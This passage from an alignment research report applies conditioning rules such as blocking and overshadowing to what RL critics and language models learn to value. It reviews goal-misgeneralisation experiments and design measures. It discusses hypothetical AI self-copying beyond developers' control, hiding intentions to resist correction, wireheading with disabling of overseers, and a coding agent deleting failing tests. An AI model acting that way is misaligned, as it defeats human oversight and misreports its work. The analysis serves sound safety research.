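The first premise therefore holds for TD critics and for the brain-like systems Byrnes has in mind, but not for most language models. The argument does not need all of that premise, because blocking, overshadowing and the pull towards early cues require only a predictor that adds up features, and a critic trained on final rewards can also add them up.

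### Concepts instead of lights and tones

The conditioning rules come from studies of animals learning about lights, tones and levers. A capable AI system would be more likely to value things like honesty or a working program, and it is reasonable to doubt that the rules apply well to those.

Seth Herd, who has built computer models of the brain's dopamine system, thinks people come to value abstract concepts through the same learning process that gives value to cues for simple rewards. In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), he proposes that a person values freedom because their concept of freedom triggers dopamine release. This is an extrapolation, because the precise evidence comes from animals and simple rewards, although brain scans show related activity when people receive money or social approval. Herd also considers the obvious objection that a brain that could reward itself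 by thinking of freedom might do nothing but daydream. He answers that a critic could easily learn to tell an idle thought of freedom from a plan to achieve it.

If the critic can receive concepts as features, those concepts compete in the same way. *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the example of an imaginary chatbot whose critic has access to the internal representations of a model that predicts how users will reply. Human raters reward answers that seem helpful and honest. The critic might learn to value answers that match what the model believes, or answers that match what the model thinks the user believes. The second concept is about as simple and predicts reward better.

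Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 answers are true and the user believes them, and these earn a reward of 1. Another five are true but the user thinks they are false, and these earn 0. The last five are false but the user believes them, and these earn 1. A critic with one feature for whether an answer is true and another for whether the user believes it can predict every reward by giving a weight of 1 to the user's belief and 0 to truth. It can distinguish the two features only by the ten answers where they differ. "Finders Keepers" would not protect honesty here even if the critic had learned it first, because the user's belief predicts reward better.

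When the two features always occur together in training, the reward cannot distinguish between them. Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying, which is indistinguishable from a penalty for being caught lying as long as the overseer catches every lie. The critic is least reliable when it evaluates a new idea, because it has to estimate the idea's value from its resemblance to old ones.

Richer concepts could also help. A language model has learned a great deal about honesty from human text, so the intended concept may be available when reinforcement learning begins. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that starting from human reasoning probably helps to explain why current models are mostly nice. But it also warns that a critic trained from scratch might learn a messy collection of patterns that matches no human concept.

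The objection therefore changes which features compete without removing the competition, but it makes the rules much harder to apply. An experimenter can measure how fast a rat learns about a light, but nobody has a list of the concepts in a large network or knows beforehand how readily a critic will learn about each one.

### Acting on value and acting on reward

The third premise conflicts with the usual description of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to maximise its reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes that description in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. He does not expect training to produce such agents by default.

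Turner's main example is an AI that puts rubbish in a bin. Each time it does so, a person presses a button to reward it. This strengthens whatever computations led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the AI works out that the button causes the reward. Turner asks why the AI would then press the button, since training has never strengthened any thoughts about it. If the AI cares about clearing up rubbish, it may also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into an AI that cares about the button, and then the rubbish would stay on the floor.

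According to some theorems, reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems do not apply because they assume the agent tries everything. Such an agent would eventually travel across the world for a very rewarding drug. People don't, and an AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

Turner's argument also supports the second premise. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its surroundings, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as it selects for earning reward. But he allows that an agent trained on many different tasks might come to care about reward, since thoughts about reward help with every task while thoughts about rubbish help with only one. The conditioning rules also support this possibility, because a feature that predicts reward in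 every task is more informative than one that predicts it only in some.

In a note added in 2023, Turner says that his essay is about learners that adjust their behaviour directly without using a model of the world, including those trained by PPO. A planner may be different, because an agent that works out the consequences of its actions could infer their value afresh, as the student did with the number 14 bus, instead of relying on out-of-date stored values.

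Byrnes replies to this in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), which criticises a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton for AI that learns mainly from its own experience. He points out that complex plans in actor-critic systems generally depend on the learned critic to judge their results. A chess program can check an imagined checkmate against the rules, but a program that imagines writing a report usually cannot calculate whether its overseer will be pleased, so it needs a learned estimate. Planning can correct mistakes about how to reach an outcome, but if the critic misjudges the outcome itself, planning cannot correct that error.

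Byrnes uses addictive drugs to show that the value people place on something can differ from the reward it would give them. He has never taken cocaine, and the idea doesn't appeal to him even though he knows it would produce intense feelings. The critic in his brain has learned from experience, not from reading about the drug. Many people also avoid drugs they expect to find highly rewarding, and some people with an opioid addiction take medicine that blocks the reward.

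Herd finds the critic's role hopeful because, if one component determines what a system wants, engineers could read the system's preferences there and perhaps edit them. For example, they might prompt the system to think about human flourishing and then raise the value of whatever concepts were active.

A commenter objected that heroin would excite the brain's reward system, yet most people do not want it. In his view, the actor stores that preference as a result of the person's whole history. Herd replied that the critic trained the actor, and that it also gives a very low value to life as an addict when someone thinks ahead. They were partly talking about different things, because the commenter meant the innate reward circuits and Herd meant a critic that had already learned from experience. But the commenter's point is serious for language models, because Qi and colleagues discard their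 critic after training, so anything the finished model pursues must be in the model itself.

This weakens Herd's proposal more than it weakens the premise. A finished model usually receives no reward while people use it, so its choices have to come from what it learned in training. The third premise is the best supported of the four, provided that "learned value" includes preferences built into the actor.

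### Whether correction comes in time

Byrnes himself supplies one of the best objections to the fourth premise when he argues that a mouse soon unlearns a cue that stops working. An AI that keeps learning should do the same. Its developers can also watch what it does, switch it off, change the reward or the training tasks, and try again. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop and agrees that it works well today.

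He expects it to fail for two reasons. First, some actions cannot be undone. If the critic wrongly favours a plan to copy the system to computers outside its developers' control, the critic may learn from the result, but the copy will already have been made. Second, an AI that plans well enough will treat its developers' corrections as an obstacle. An AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because cancer is less likely to be cured if it stops trying. It might hide its intentions until nobody could interfere.

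So the timing of value learning matters. Early in training, a system has poorly formed goals but is too incompetent to protect them. Byrnes hopes it will later become corrigible, meaning that it wants people to remain able to correct it and switch it off. The danger is that it could become competent enough to protect its poorly formed goals before then.

More training does not necessarily help, because it pushes the critic towards accurate predictions of reward. A perfectly accurate critic would place a very high value on seizing control of the reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. Unlike a person in a drugged stupor, a wireheading system would still be dangerous. People would be likely to shut it down and repair the fault, which would give it a reason to disable them first. Byrnes calls this a catch-22, because a critic that predicts reward imperfectly may also value the wrong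 things. He concludes that a designer should judge each change to the critic by whether it brings the system closer to what the designer intended, even if the critic then predicts reward less accurately. One possible response is to stop the critic's learning at the right moment.

Turner is less worried about wireheading because his rubbish-collecting AI would avoid the reward button to protect its existing goal. But if that goal were bad, the AI would also protect it from developers trying to change it.

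The conditioning experiments support the fourth premise least, because their animals always got another trial. That premise depends on how capable a system becomes before anyone notices what it values, and on whether its mistakes can be undone. A film recommender could satisfy the other three premises and do little harm before someone corrected it.

### Treating means as ends

Under the four premises, the reward is right and the learned value is wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a related failure in which the reward itself is wrong. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that learns from her choices should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

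They call the mistake conflating reward and value. If r is what a person wants for its own sake and V is the value the person attaches to a situation because of what may follow, the assistant learns a proxy reward

proxy = (1 − β)r + βV

where β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. Adding a constant to the proxy, or multiplying it by a positive number, makes no difference to which behaviour it favours.

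Their main example has three states. In the common state, an agent that tries to move on reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε at each step. There it receives a reward of −1 per step and can either stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. In the table, ε is 0.01, M is 100 and β is 0.05, and values are relative to the common state.

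| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps on average to complete the cycle and earns 99 in true reward, or 0.97 per step. Under the proxy, the same behaviour earns about 1.02 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal forever earns 3.9 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay there, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the degree of conflation, this happens if M is large enough and ε small enough.

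A common way of learning rewards can mistake value for reward. People watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better clip in each pair. The learning program is designed on the assumption that people judge only the reward within the clips, but they also consider where each clip leaves the agent. If two one-step clips start in the same state, they differ only in the value of the state where they end, and the program records that value as reward. If enough of these comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

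Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when an agent can return often to states with high value and poor reward, but not to states with high reward. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that had learned to treat the first minute as rewarding in itself might repeat it endlessly, since a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward. Similarly, an AI that got reward for steps towards shutting itself down might stay on to keep taking them. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they say that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition exactly. But they point to a game-playing agent that, given a learned reward, stayed at the top of a ladder and never finished the level.

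As in second-order conditioning, a means here gains value from the end it leads to. However, the agent's own experience can correct a mistake made by the critic, while only new information from people can correct a mistake in the reward. Suppose a critic that learns from the true reward gives the instrumental goal a value of 97. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step the agent stays there produces an error of −1 + 0.99 × 97 − 97 = −1.97, so the value falls and the agent eventually leaves. Under the proxy reward, the agent receives 3.9 at every step, so even an accurate critic will rate staying as the best choice.

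### Predictions for trained systems

Experimenters can test the conditioning rules in AI if they can control which features appear in training and then present each one alone. They need to test the critic's estimates and the agent's choices separately, because an actor can form a habit that the critic's estimates no longer support. In the table, A and B are features that accompany or precede reward.

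| Rule | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order conditioning | A new cue that leads only to a valued cue gains value for a while under one-step TD, but not in a critic trained on full returns | The cue gains nothing under TD, or gains as much with full returns |
| Blocking | If the system learns about A first and then trains on A and B together, B gains little value | B gains as much as it does when the system learns about both from the start |
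| Overshadowing | If A and B appear together from the start, the one the system learns faster alone takes more of the value | Learning speed for each feature alone does not predict how they share the value |
| Information | If A also appears without B and without reward, value moves from A to B | A keeps its value after many such episodes, though the system can detect B |
| Earliest reliable cue | If A starts before B and lasts until the reward, A takes value from B even when the system learned about B first | B, tested alone, keeps all its value |
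| Stored value | If A's value came from B and B loses its value while A is absent, a system without a model or replay keeps pursuing A until it meets A again | The system stops pursuing A before meeting it again, though A and B share no features |
| Inferred value | A planner that learns that A leads to B, and later that B leads to reward, will seek A without ever having received reward after it | The planner ignores A, though it correctly predicts that A leads to B and B to reward |
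| Sign-tracking | If approaching A cancels the reward, an agent with a strong, fixed push towards valued cues keeps approaching, while an ordinary actor-critic agent stops | Both agents stop equally soon, or the ordinary agent persists just as long |

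## What trained agents have turned out to value

Most of the evidence about what trained agents value comes from experiments in which researchers trained an agent on one set of game levels, changed something, and watched where the agent went. The researchers rarely set out to test conditioning rules, so their experiments cover only some of the predictions in the table. The experiment that comes closest to testing those rules is from 2026, and its mathematics comes partly from Rescorla and Wagner.

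### The coin and the wall

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the coin experiment in CoinRun, a platform game (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, beside a wall. Even after training for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, the agents generally ran past the coin when the experimenters moved it, though they still dodged the obstacles.

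The agents learned by PPO, so each had a critic that the experimenters could examine. They averaged its value estimates over 950 images from different parts of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Overshadowing could explain this if the critic learned about the wall much faster than about the coin, but nobody measured that.

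The experimenters also made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back, but the actor had learned to go right. This is a problem for Herd's hope that engineers could read a system's preferences from its critic. An engineer who read this critic would have learned that the coin didn't matter, but would have wrongly expected the agent to stay near the wall.

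An earlier study of CoinRun, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), traced which parts of the picture affected the critic's estimate in ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end. It found that coins did raise the estimate, while buzzsaws lowered it. At one point the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. This may be compatible with the later finding, since a three-point jump could disappear in an average over many images, and the shape happened to be next to a wall.

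Hilton and colleagues also edited the network to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, so the feature they had found affected the agent's actions as well as the critic's estimates. In another test they trained an agent on only 100 levels. Its critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how long the level took. The critic relied on irrelevant background objects, which predicted reward as well as the coin did across so few levels. Agents trained this way finished nearly all their training levels but only 62 to 64 per cent of new ones.

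### How often a proxy has to fail

If a cue sometimes appears without reward, value should move from that cue to one that predicts reward better. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

In other games the exceptions had to be more common. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept favouring the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10 per cent of the levels. When the cheese was usually on a dish, the mouse learned to seek the cheese rather than the dish if the two were separate in about 1 per cent of the levels.

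Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, even rare exceptions should eventually move all the value to the cheese. But if only one level in a thousand is an exception, this should take roughly a thousand times as many levels as it would if they all were. Consistent with this, training for much longer helped slightly in the dish experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that little reward is at stake. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward, so a training method that stops slightly short of the best result may never correct this behaviour.

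### Keys, shields and trees

The agents that collected too many keys came from the same 2021 study as the coin experiment. Sometimes such an agent headed for the pictures of the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them. The experiment doesn't show that this was sign-tracking, though it looks similar. Going towards keys had always helped in training, so an ordinary actor could have learned it as a habit.

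Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected more examples in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is still capable of the intended task in the new setting. In one of their games, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it but earn no points. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, then played games of 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters partway through these longer games, but it kept collecting shields and missed apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not make this mistake. With both the shields and the keys, agents kept pursuing a means to a goal after it had stopped being useful. These are not cases of second-order conditioning, because both objects were associated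 with better results during training.

Another agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The experimenters then replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and losing points, even though it could observe its past rewards. Training had ended, so the losses could not change what it had learned.

In a third game, the agent never stopped learning. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As it got better at chopping, it cleared the forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees. This supports Byrnes's view that a learner which keeps learning will correct its mistakes. But in a version where a cleared forest never grew back, the agent still cut down every tree, and no later learning could restore them.

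Misgeneralisation can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?"

### Coloured shapes in mazes

In these games the experimenters seldom controlled which feature an agent learned about first. Jason Brown and Edward Young controlled this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train agents to find an object in small mazes, which the agents saw as images. The object was a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, and it was black, red or blue, giving 12 possible goals. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step.

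Twelve agents each learned one goal over 3 million steps. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. This produced 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents including the original twelve. They later trained another 190 agents, some of whose mazes contained a second object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

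To find out what an agent valued, the researchers placed it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes for these tests, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with every pair.

The agents chose fairly consistently between objects they had never seen together, even though hardly anything in training had required that. Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, as chess federations do for players, and predicted that the agent would prefer the object with the higher score. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. With near ties left out, the scores predicted the preferred object for 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, averaged over all 298 agents.

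Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. But the balance depended on the object an agent was trained to reach. An agent trained to reach a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Colour also had more influence than shape in a maze that Langosco and colleagues had used. Their agent had learned to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests. Salience seems to depend on the images and the network, so these results don't show that shape is more salient than colour to neural networks in general, and an experimenter has to measure salience each time.

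The two-stage agents kept their early values. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited how much it came to value the new one. For instance, an agent that already valued red objects and then trained on a red cross came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Some agents' scores did not drop when the goal changed, because they were already pursuing one of its features. They had little reward left to gain, so training did little to change them.

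### Deriving the update rule

Brown and Young model these agents with a few adjustable numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million. An object's value, V, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If it is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

p = eⱽ / (1 + eⱽ)

so a value of 0 gives an even chance. Training increases the quantity

J = p + τh(p)

The second term keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Here h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half, and the constant τ (tau) sets the weight of the entropy.

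The rule for changing a feature's value comes from the slope of J with respect to V. The slope of J with respect to p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p), which equals 1 − τV because the logarithm is −V by the definition of p. The slope of p with respect to V is p(1 − p). Multiplying these two slopes gives the slope of J with respect to V, which is p(1 − p)(1 − τV).

In the simplest version of the model, the value of feature i is its salience sᵢ times an adjustable weight. Training changes the weight by sᵢ times the slope of J, and the feature's value changes by sᵢ times that amount again:

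ΔVᵢ = sᵢ² × p(1 − p) × (1 − τV)

Taking τ out of the last bracket gives

ΔVᵢ = [sᵢ² τ p(1 − p)] × (1/τ − V)

This has the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, ΔVᵢ = αᵢ(r − ΣV). The first bracket is the learning rate, 1/τ takes the place of the reward, and V is the sum of the values of the features present. The main difference is that the learning rate varies, because p(1 − p) shrinks as the agent becomes more certain to reach the object or ignore it.

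In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. For example, it can lower the value of rings when the goal is a cross. The fitted value of τ is 0.698, so 1/τ is 1.43 and the modelled agent reaches its goal 81 per cent of the time. The fitted learning strengths, which correspond to sᵢ², are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus sign, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black.

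Brown and Young present the persistence and blocking effects in charts without printed numbers. The table gives their approximate sizes, calculated from these fitted strengths on the assumption that all values start at zero and each stage of training runs until the error is zero.

| Goals in training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond | Value of blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
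| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

In the second row, the blue diamond is still worth 1.30 after the agent has learned to reach the red cross, which is worth 1.43. The model predicts that this agent, given both objects, would go to its old goal 41 per cent of the time and its new one 47 per cent. Blue and the diamond keep most of their value because the second stage contains no blue objects or diamonds, so the agent never encounters either feature without reward. A light keeps its value for the same reason while an experimenter extinguishes the tone.

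The third row shows blocking. The red diamond has already made red valuable, so the red cross starts the second stage at 0.60 and the cross ends at 0.36, little more than a third of what it gains when the agent trains only on the red cross.

### How much the order matters

Most of that drop, from 0.97 to 0.36, comes from the shared feature, and only a small part comes from learning about red first. If the agent trained on the red diamond and the red cross together, more of the value would go to red simply because it appears in both goals, and the same model would give the cross a value of 0.48. Better evidence for blocking comes from Brown and Young, who compared agents that learned the same two goals in opposite orders. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross much less if it came second, but the order had no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common.

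Taking the order of the training stages into account also did little to improve their predictions. Their full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 87.1 per cent for a version that ignored the order. A version that considered only the last stage was right 77.3 per cent of the time, so earlier training still mattered a good deal. One reason order added so little is that it should matter mainly when the two goals share exactly one feature, which is true of only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents. Order made more difference in a harder test, in which they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of those with two. In that test, ignoring the order raised the prediction error from 0.185 to 0.202, compared with 0.378 for random guessing.

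The experiment measured choices, which come from the actor. Each network also had a critic, but Brown and Young did not report what it valued, and the two can differ, as the CoinRun agents show. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, from one random starting point, so any single agent's preferences could be due to chance, although the patterns across many agents are more reliable. They also estimated salience from the agents' choices. A stricter test of overshadowing would measure how fast an agent learns about a colour or a shape by itself, then use that to predict how the two share the value. The experiment also used only one kind of network and one kind of maze.

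### Gradient starvation

A similar competition occurs in networks that learn from labelled examples rather than from rewards. Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of lemons from photographs of limes. Either colour or shape is enough to separate them. At the start, the network gives the right answer a probability of 50 per cent, so the error is 0.5. If it learns about colour first and soon gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent, the error falls to 0.01. The network now learns about shape fifty times more slowly than it would have at the start, because colour has removed most of the error.

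*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. The gradient is the signal used to adjust a network's weights. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with a small network that had to separate two groups of points. The network used both coordinates when it needed both. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate was sufficient, the network ignored the vertical one. Training for longer did not change this, and neither did several standard remedies or a different network design.

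This resembles blocking and overshadowing, because one feature leaves too little error for the network to learn another. A network trained on labels could therefore already favour some features over others before it receives any reward.

Whether blocking occurs depends on whether the system learns from prediction error. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) shows this for linear transformers, a simplified relative of the networks behind most language models, which store associations as they read. An earlier cue blocks a later one if the network adds only what its store failed to predict, which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but not if it simply adds each new pairing. With a learning rate of 0.1 and eight earlier pairings, the calculated strength of the added cue is 57 per cent lower than it would be without those pairings. The paper's simulations match its formulas almost exactly, which confirms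 the algebra but doesn't show that a trained language model behaves this way. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) reproduces blocking and overshadowing in a network that is designed to resemble the cortex and learns more slowly when nothing surprising happens. This shows that a network can have these properties, but not that ordinary training produces them.

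### Value predictions inside language models

A finished language model usually has no separate critic to examine, but its neurons may carry something similar. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small additional network to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer, which they call value neurons, were enough for this prediction.

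Predictions made before the model had written anything were better than chance but not very accurate, averaging 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The length of the question alone scored 0.62. Switching the neurons off had a much larger effect. One model normally solved 75.2 per cent of a set of mathematical problems, but an average of only 20.3 per cent when Xu and colleagues silenced the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one of four early layers. When they silenced the same number of neurons at random, it solved 74.6 per cent. Factual recall hardly changed in the one layer where they tested it. Xu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually strong activity.

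They also found neurons whose activity followed the TD error, calculated from how each paragraph of an answer changed the chance of success. In their examples, one such neuron peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. They named these dopamine neurons, but the resemblance is limited because the dopamine signal in animals drives learning, while these neurons were active in models that had finished training.

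In this study, "value" means a forecast of the model's chance of being right, and a system can forecast an outcome without preferring it. To show that a model values a cue in the sense relevant to this report, an experimenter would have to show that the cue raises the forecast and that the model then acts to produce the cue.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a devaluation test. A language-model agent first learns which response earns which outcome. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting that outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change. According to the paper, behaviour alone reveals little about the mechanism, so its plan relies on interventions.

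The table shows how far these experiments have tested each prediction. "None found" means a limited search found no direct test in a deep network, so one may exist.

| Prediction | Tests in trained networks |
|---|---|
| Second-order conditioning | None found |
| Blocking | Partly tested. Agents often valued a shape less when they learned it second and already valued its colour, but nobody measured their critics |
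| Overshadowing | Partly tested. Features shared value unequally, but nobody first measured how fast agents learned each one alone |
| Information | Tested in several games. Agents moved from the proxy to the real goal once the proxy failed often enough |
| Earliest reliable cue | None found |
| Stored value | A devaluation test exists for language-model agents, but no results found |
| Inferred value | None found |
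| Sign-tracking | None found |

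## How designers could steer what gets valued

Suppose a coding agent edits programs and runs their tests. It receives a reward of 1 when a reviewer accepts its work, and in training the message "all tests pass" appears before every reward. The agent's critic has one feature for the message and another for a program that does what the user asked. If the critic learns about the message twice as fast as about the program, it ends up assigning a value of 0.67 to the message and 0.33 to the working program.

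These weights predict every training reward perfectly. But if the agent deletes the failing tests, the message appears without a working program, and the critic still predicts 0.67. If the agent writes a working program and the test software crashes, the critic predicts only 0.33.

A designer can try to keep a system from valuing unintended cues by changing the tasks, the reward, or what the critic receives and learns. Changes to the critic don't apply to the many language models that developers train without one.

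### Teaching the intended feature first

The designer could begin with tasks that have no visible tests and let the critic learn the full value of a working program. When the message later appears, the reward is no longer surprising, so the message gains no value. An incomplete first stage also helps. If the value of a working program has reached 0.9 when the tests arrive, the two features share the remaining 0.1, and the message gains only 0.07.

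The best evidence comes from the maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, which often valued a shape less if they already valued the colour that came with it. In the model that Brown and Young fitted to these agents, each stage of training changes the weights as little as possible to give the new goal its full value. If the goal already has that value, the weights don't change. A cue learned first can therefore keep later cues from gaining value, whether or not designers intended the agent to value it. However, the order of training had only a small effect on the agents' preferences overall.

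The block fails if another cue starts earlier, which is how the rabbits' trained cue lost its power to a new one. A plan to get the tests passing begins before the program works and can last until the reward. If the plan starts one step earlier and the discount factor is 0.9, the plan ends up worth 0.9 and the working program 0.1, even though the critic learned about the program first. The method also assumes that the critic can recognise a working program at the start of training, but a fixed message on a screen is much easier to recognise.

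### Breaking the correlation

The designer could instead include tasks in which the message and a working program don't occur together. Some would have tests so weak that a faulty program passes, and the reviewer would reject that program. Others would have no tests, and the reviewer would reward a program that works. The only weights that fit all these tasks are 1 for a working program and 0 for the message.

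Rare exceptions lower a cue's value slowly. Suppose the learning rates are 0.2 for the message and 0.1 for the program, and in one task out of fifty a faulty program passes and earns nothing. Each exception lowers the message's value by a fifth, but the ordinary tasks that follow restore two thirds of the loss. The value takes 38 exceptions, or 1,900 tasks, to fall below 0.05. In the games described earlier, exceptions had to make up about 1 to 10 per cent of levels to correct the agents' goals.

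Unrewarded objects can also help when they appear beside the goal. Brown and Young trained some agents in mazes with a second object that earned no reward. In their model, if an agent is at first equally likely to reach the goal, the other object or neither, training lowers the value of the other object half as fast as it raises the value of the goal. If the goal is a red cross and the other object is a red ring, the ring shape loses value, and red, which both objects share, gains only half as much as the cross shape, leaving aside differences in salience.

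Of the measures here, this one has the clearest record of correcting proxy goals, but the designer has to think of the proxy first, and the reviewer has to notice when the proxy fails. If every task has tests and the reviewer wrongly accepts a fifth of the faulty programs that pass them, the most accurate weights are 0.2 for the message and 0.8 for the program, and more training of the same kind will not remove the weight on the message.

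### Limiting what the critic sees

Designers could keep a critic from attaching value to test results by never giving it those results as input. Byrnes suggests that brains restrict inputs in this way to link nausea to tastes and not to sounds. He gives two reasons for restricting a predictor's inputs. The predictor learns faster when it has fewer candidates to choose from, and a more accurate predictor is not always better for the whole system.

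For the coding agent, the designer could show the critic the program and hide the test log, so that the weight on the message is zero from the start. However, the critic may get the same information elsewhere, such as from the agent's remark that it has finished. If the critic cannot distinguish a working program from one that only looks tidy, it will value tidiness. The actor still sees the message and may form a habit of producing it, just as the CoinRun agents kept running right regardless of what their critic predicted.

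The evidence for this measure comes from animals, and Byrnes offers it as a design idea for future systems.

### Shorter delays and full returns

Suppose the agent deletes a failing test for the first time, the message appears and the reviewer rejects the work. One-step TD uses the message's value of 0.67 to update the deletion's value, so the error is 0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the deletion's value rises from 0 to 0.3, even though the attempt received no reward. A critic trained on full returns leaves the value at 0 because its prediction of 0 matches the reward of 0.

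Full returns therefore stop the message from passing value to actions that produce only the message. They do not reduce the message's own value, because the message did precede reward in training. Full returns are also noisy. If a half-finished program eventually succeeds half the time, each outcome is 0.5 away from the correct value, and the critic needs about 100 outcomes to bring the typical error down to 0.05.

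Developers have already tried full returns. Penedones and colleagues found that full returns kept value estimates from leaking through a wall, and Qi and colleagues used them to make language model training more stable. Neither group was trying to correct a proxy goal.

The designer could also shorten the delay by having the reviewer judge every edit, so that fewer cues come between an action and its reward. But a reviewer looking at an unfinished program has to judge it by signs of progress, and the agent may come to value those signs.

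### Adding intermediate rewards safely

Extra rewards along the way can help an agent learn from a late reward, but the agent may learn to pursue them instead. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each lap that took it towards the goal.

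*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to avoid such failures. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, which have the same title, illustrate the idea with a row of places that leads to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. The designer can add 3 points for every step forward. Alternatively, the designer can give each place a number, called its potential, that is 3 higher than the one before, and add the change in potential to the agent's points at each step. The agent then gains 3 points for a step forward and loses 3 for a step back.

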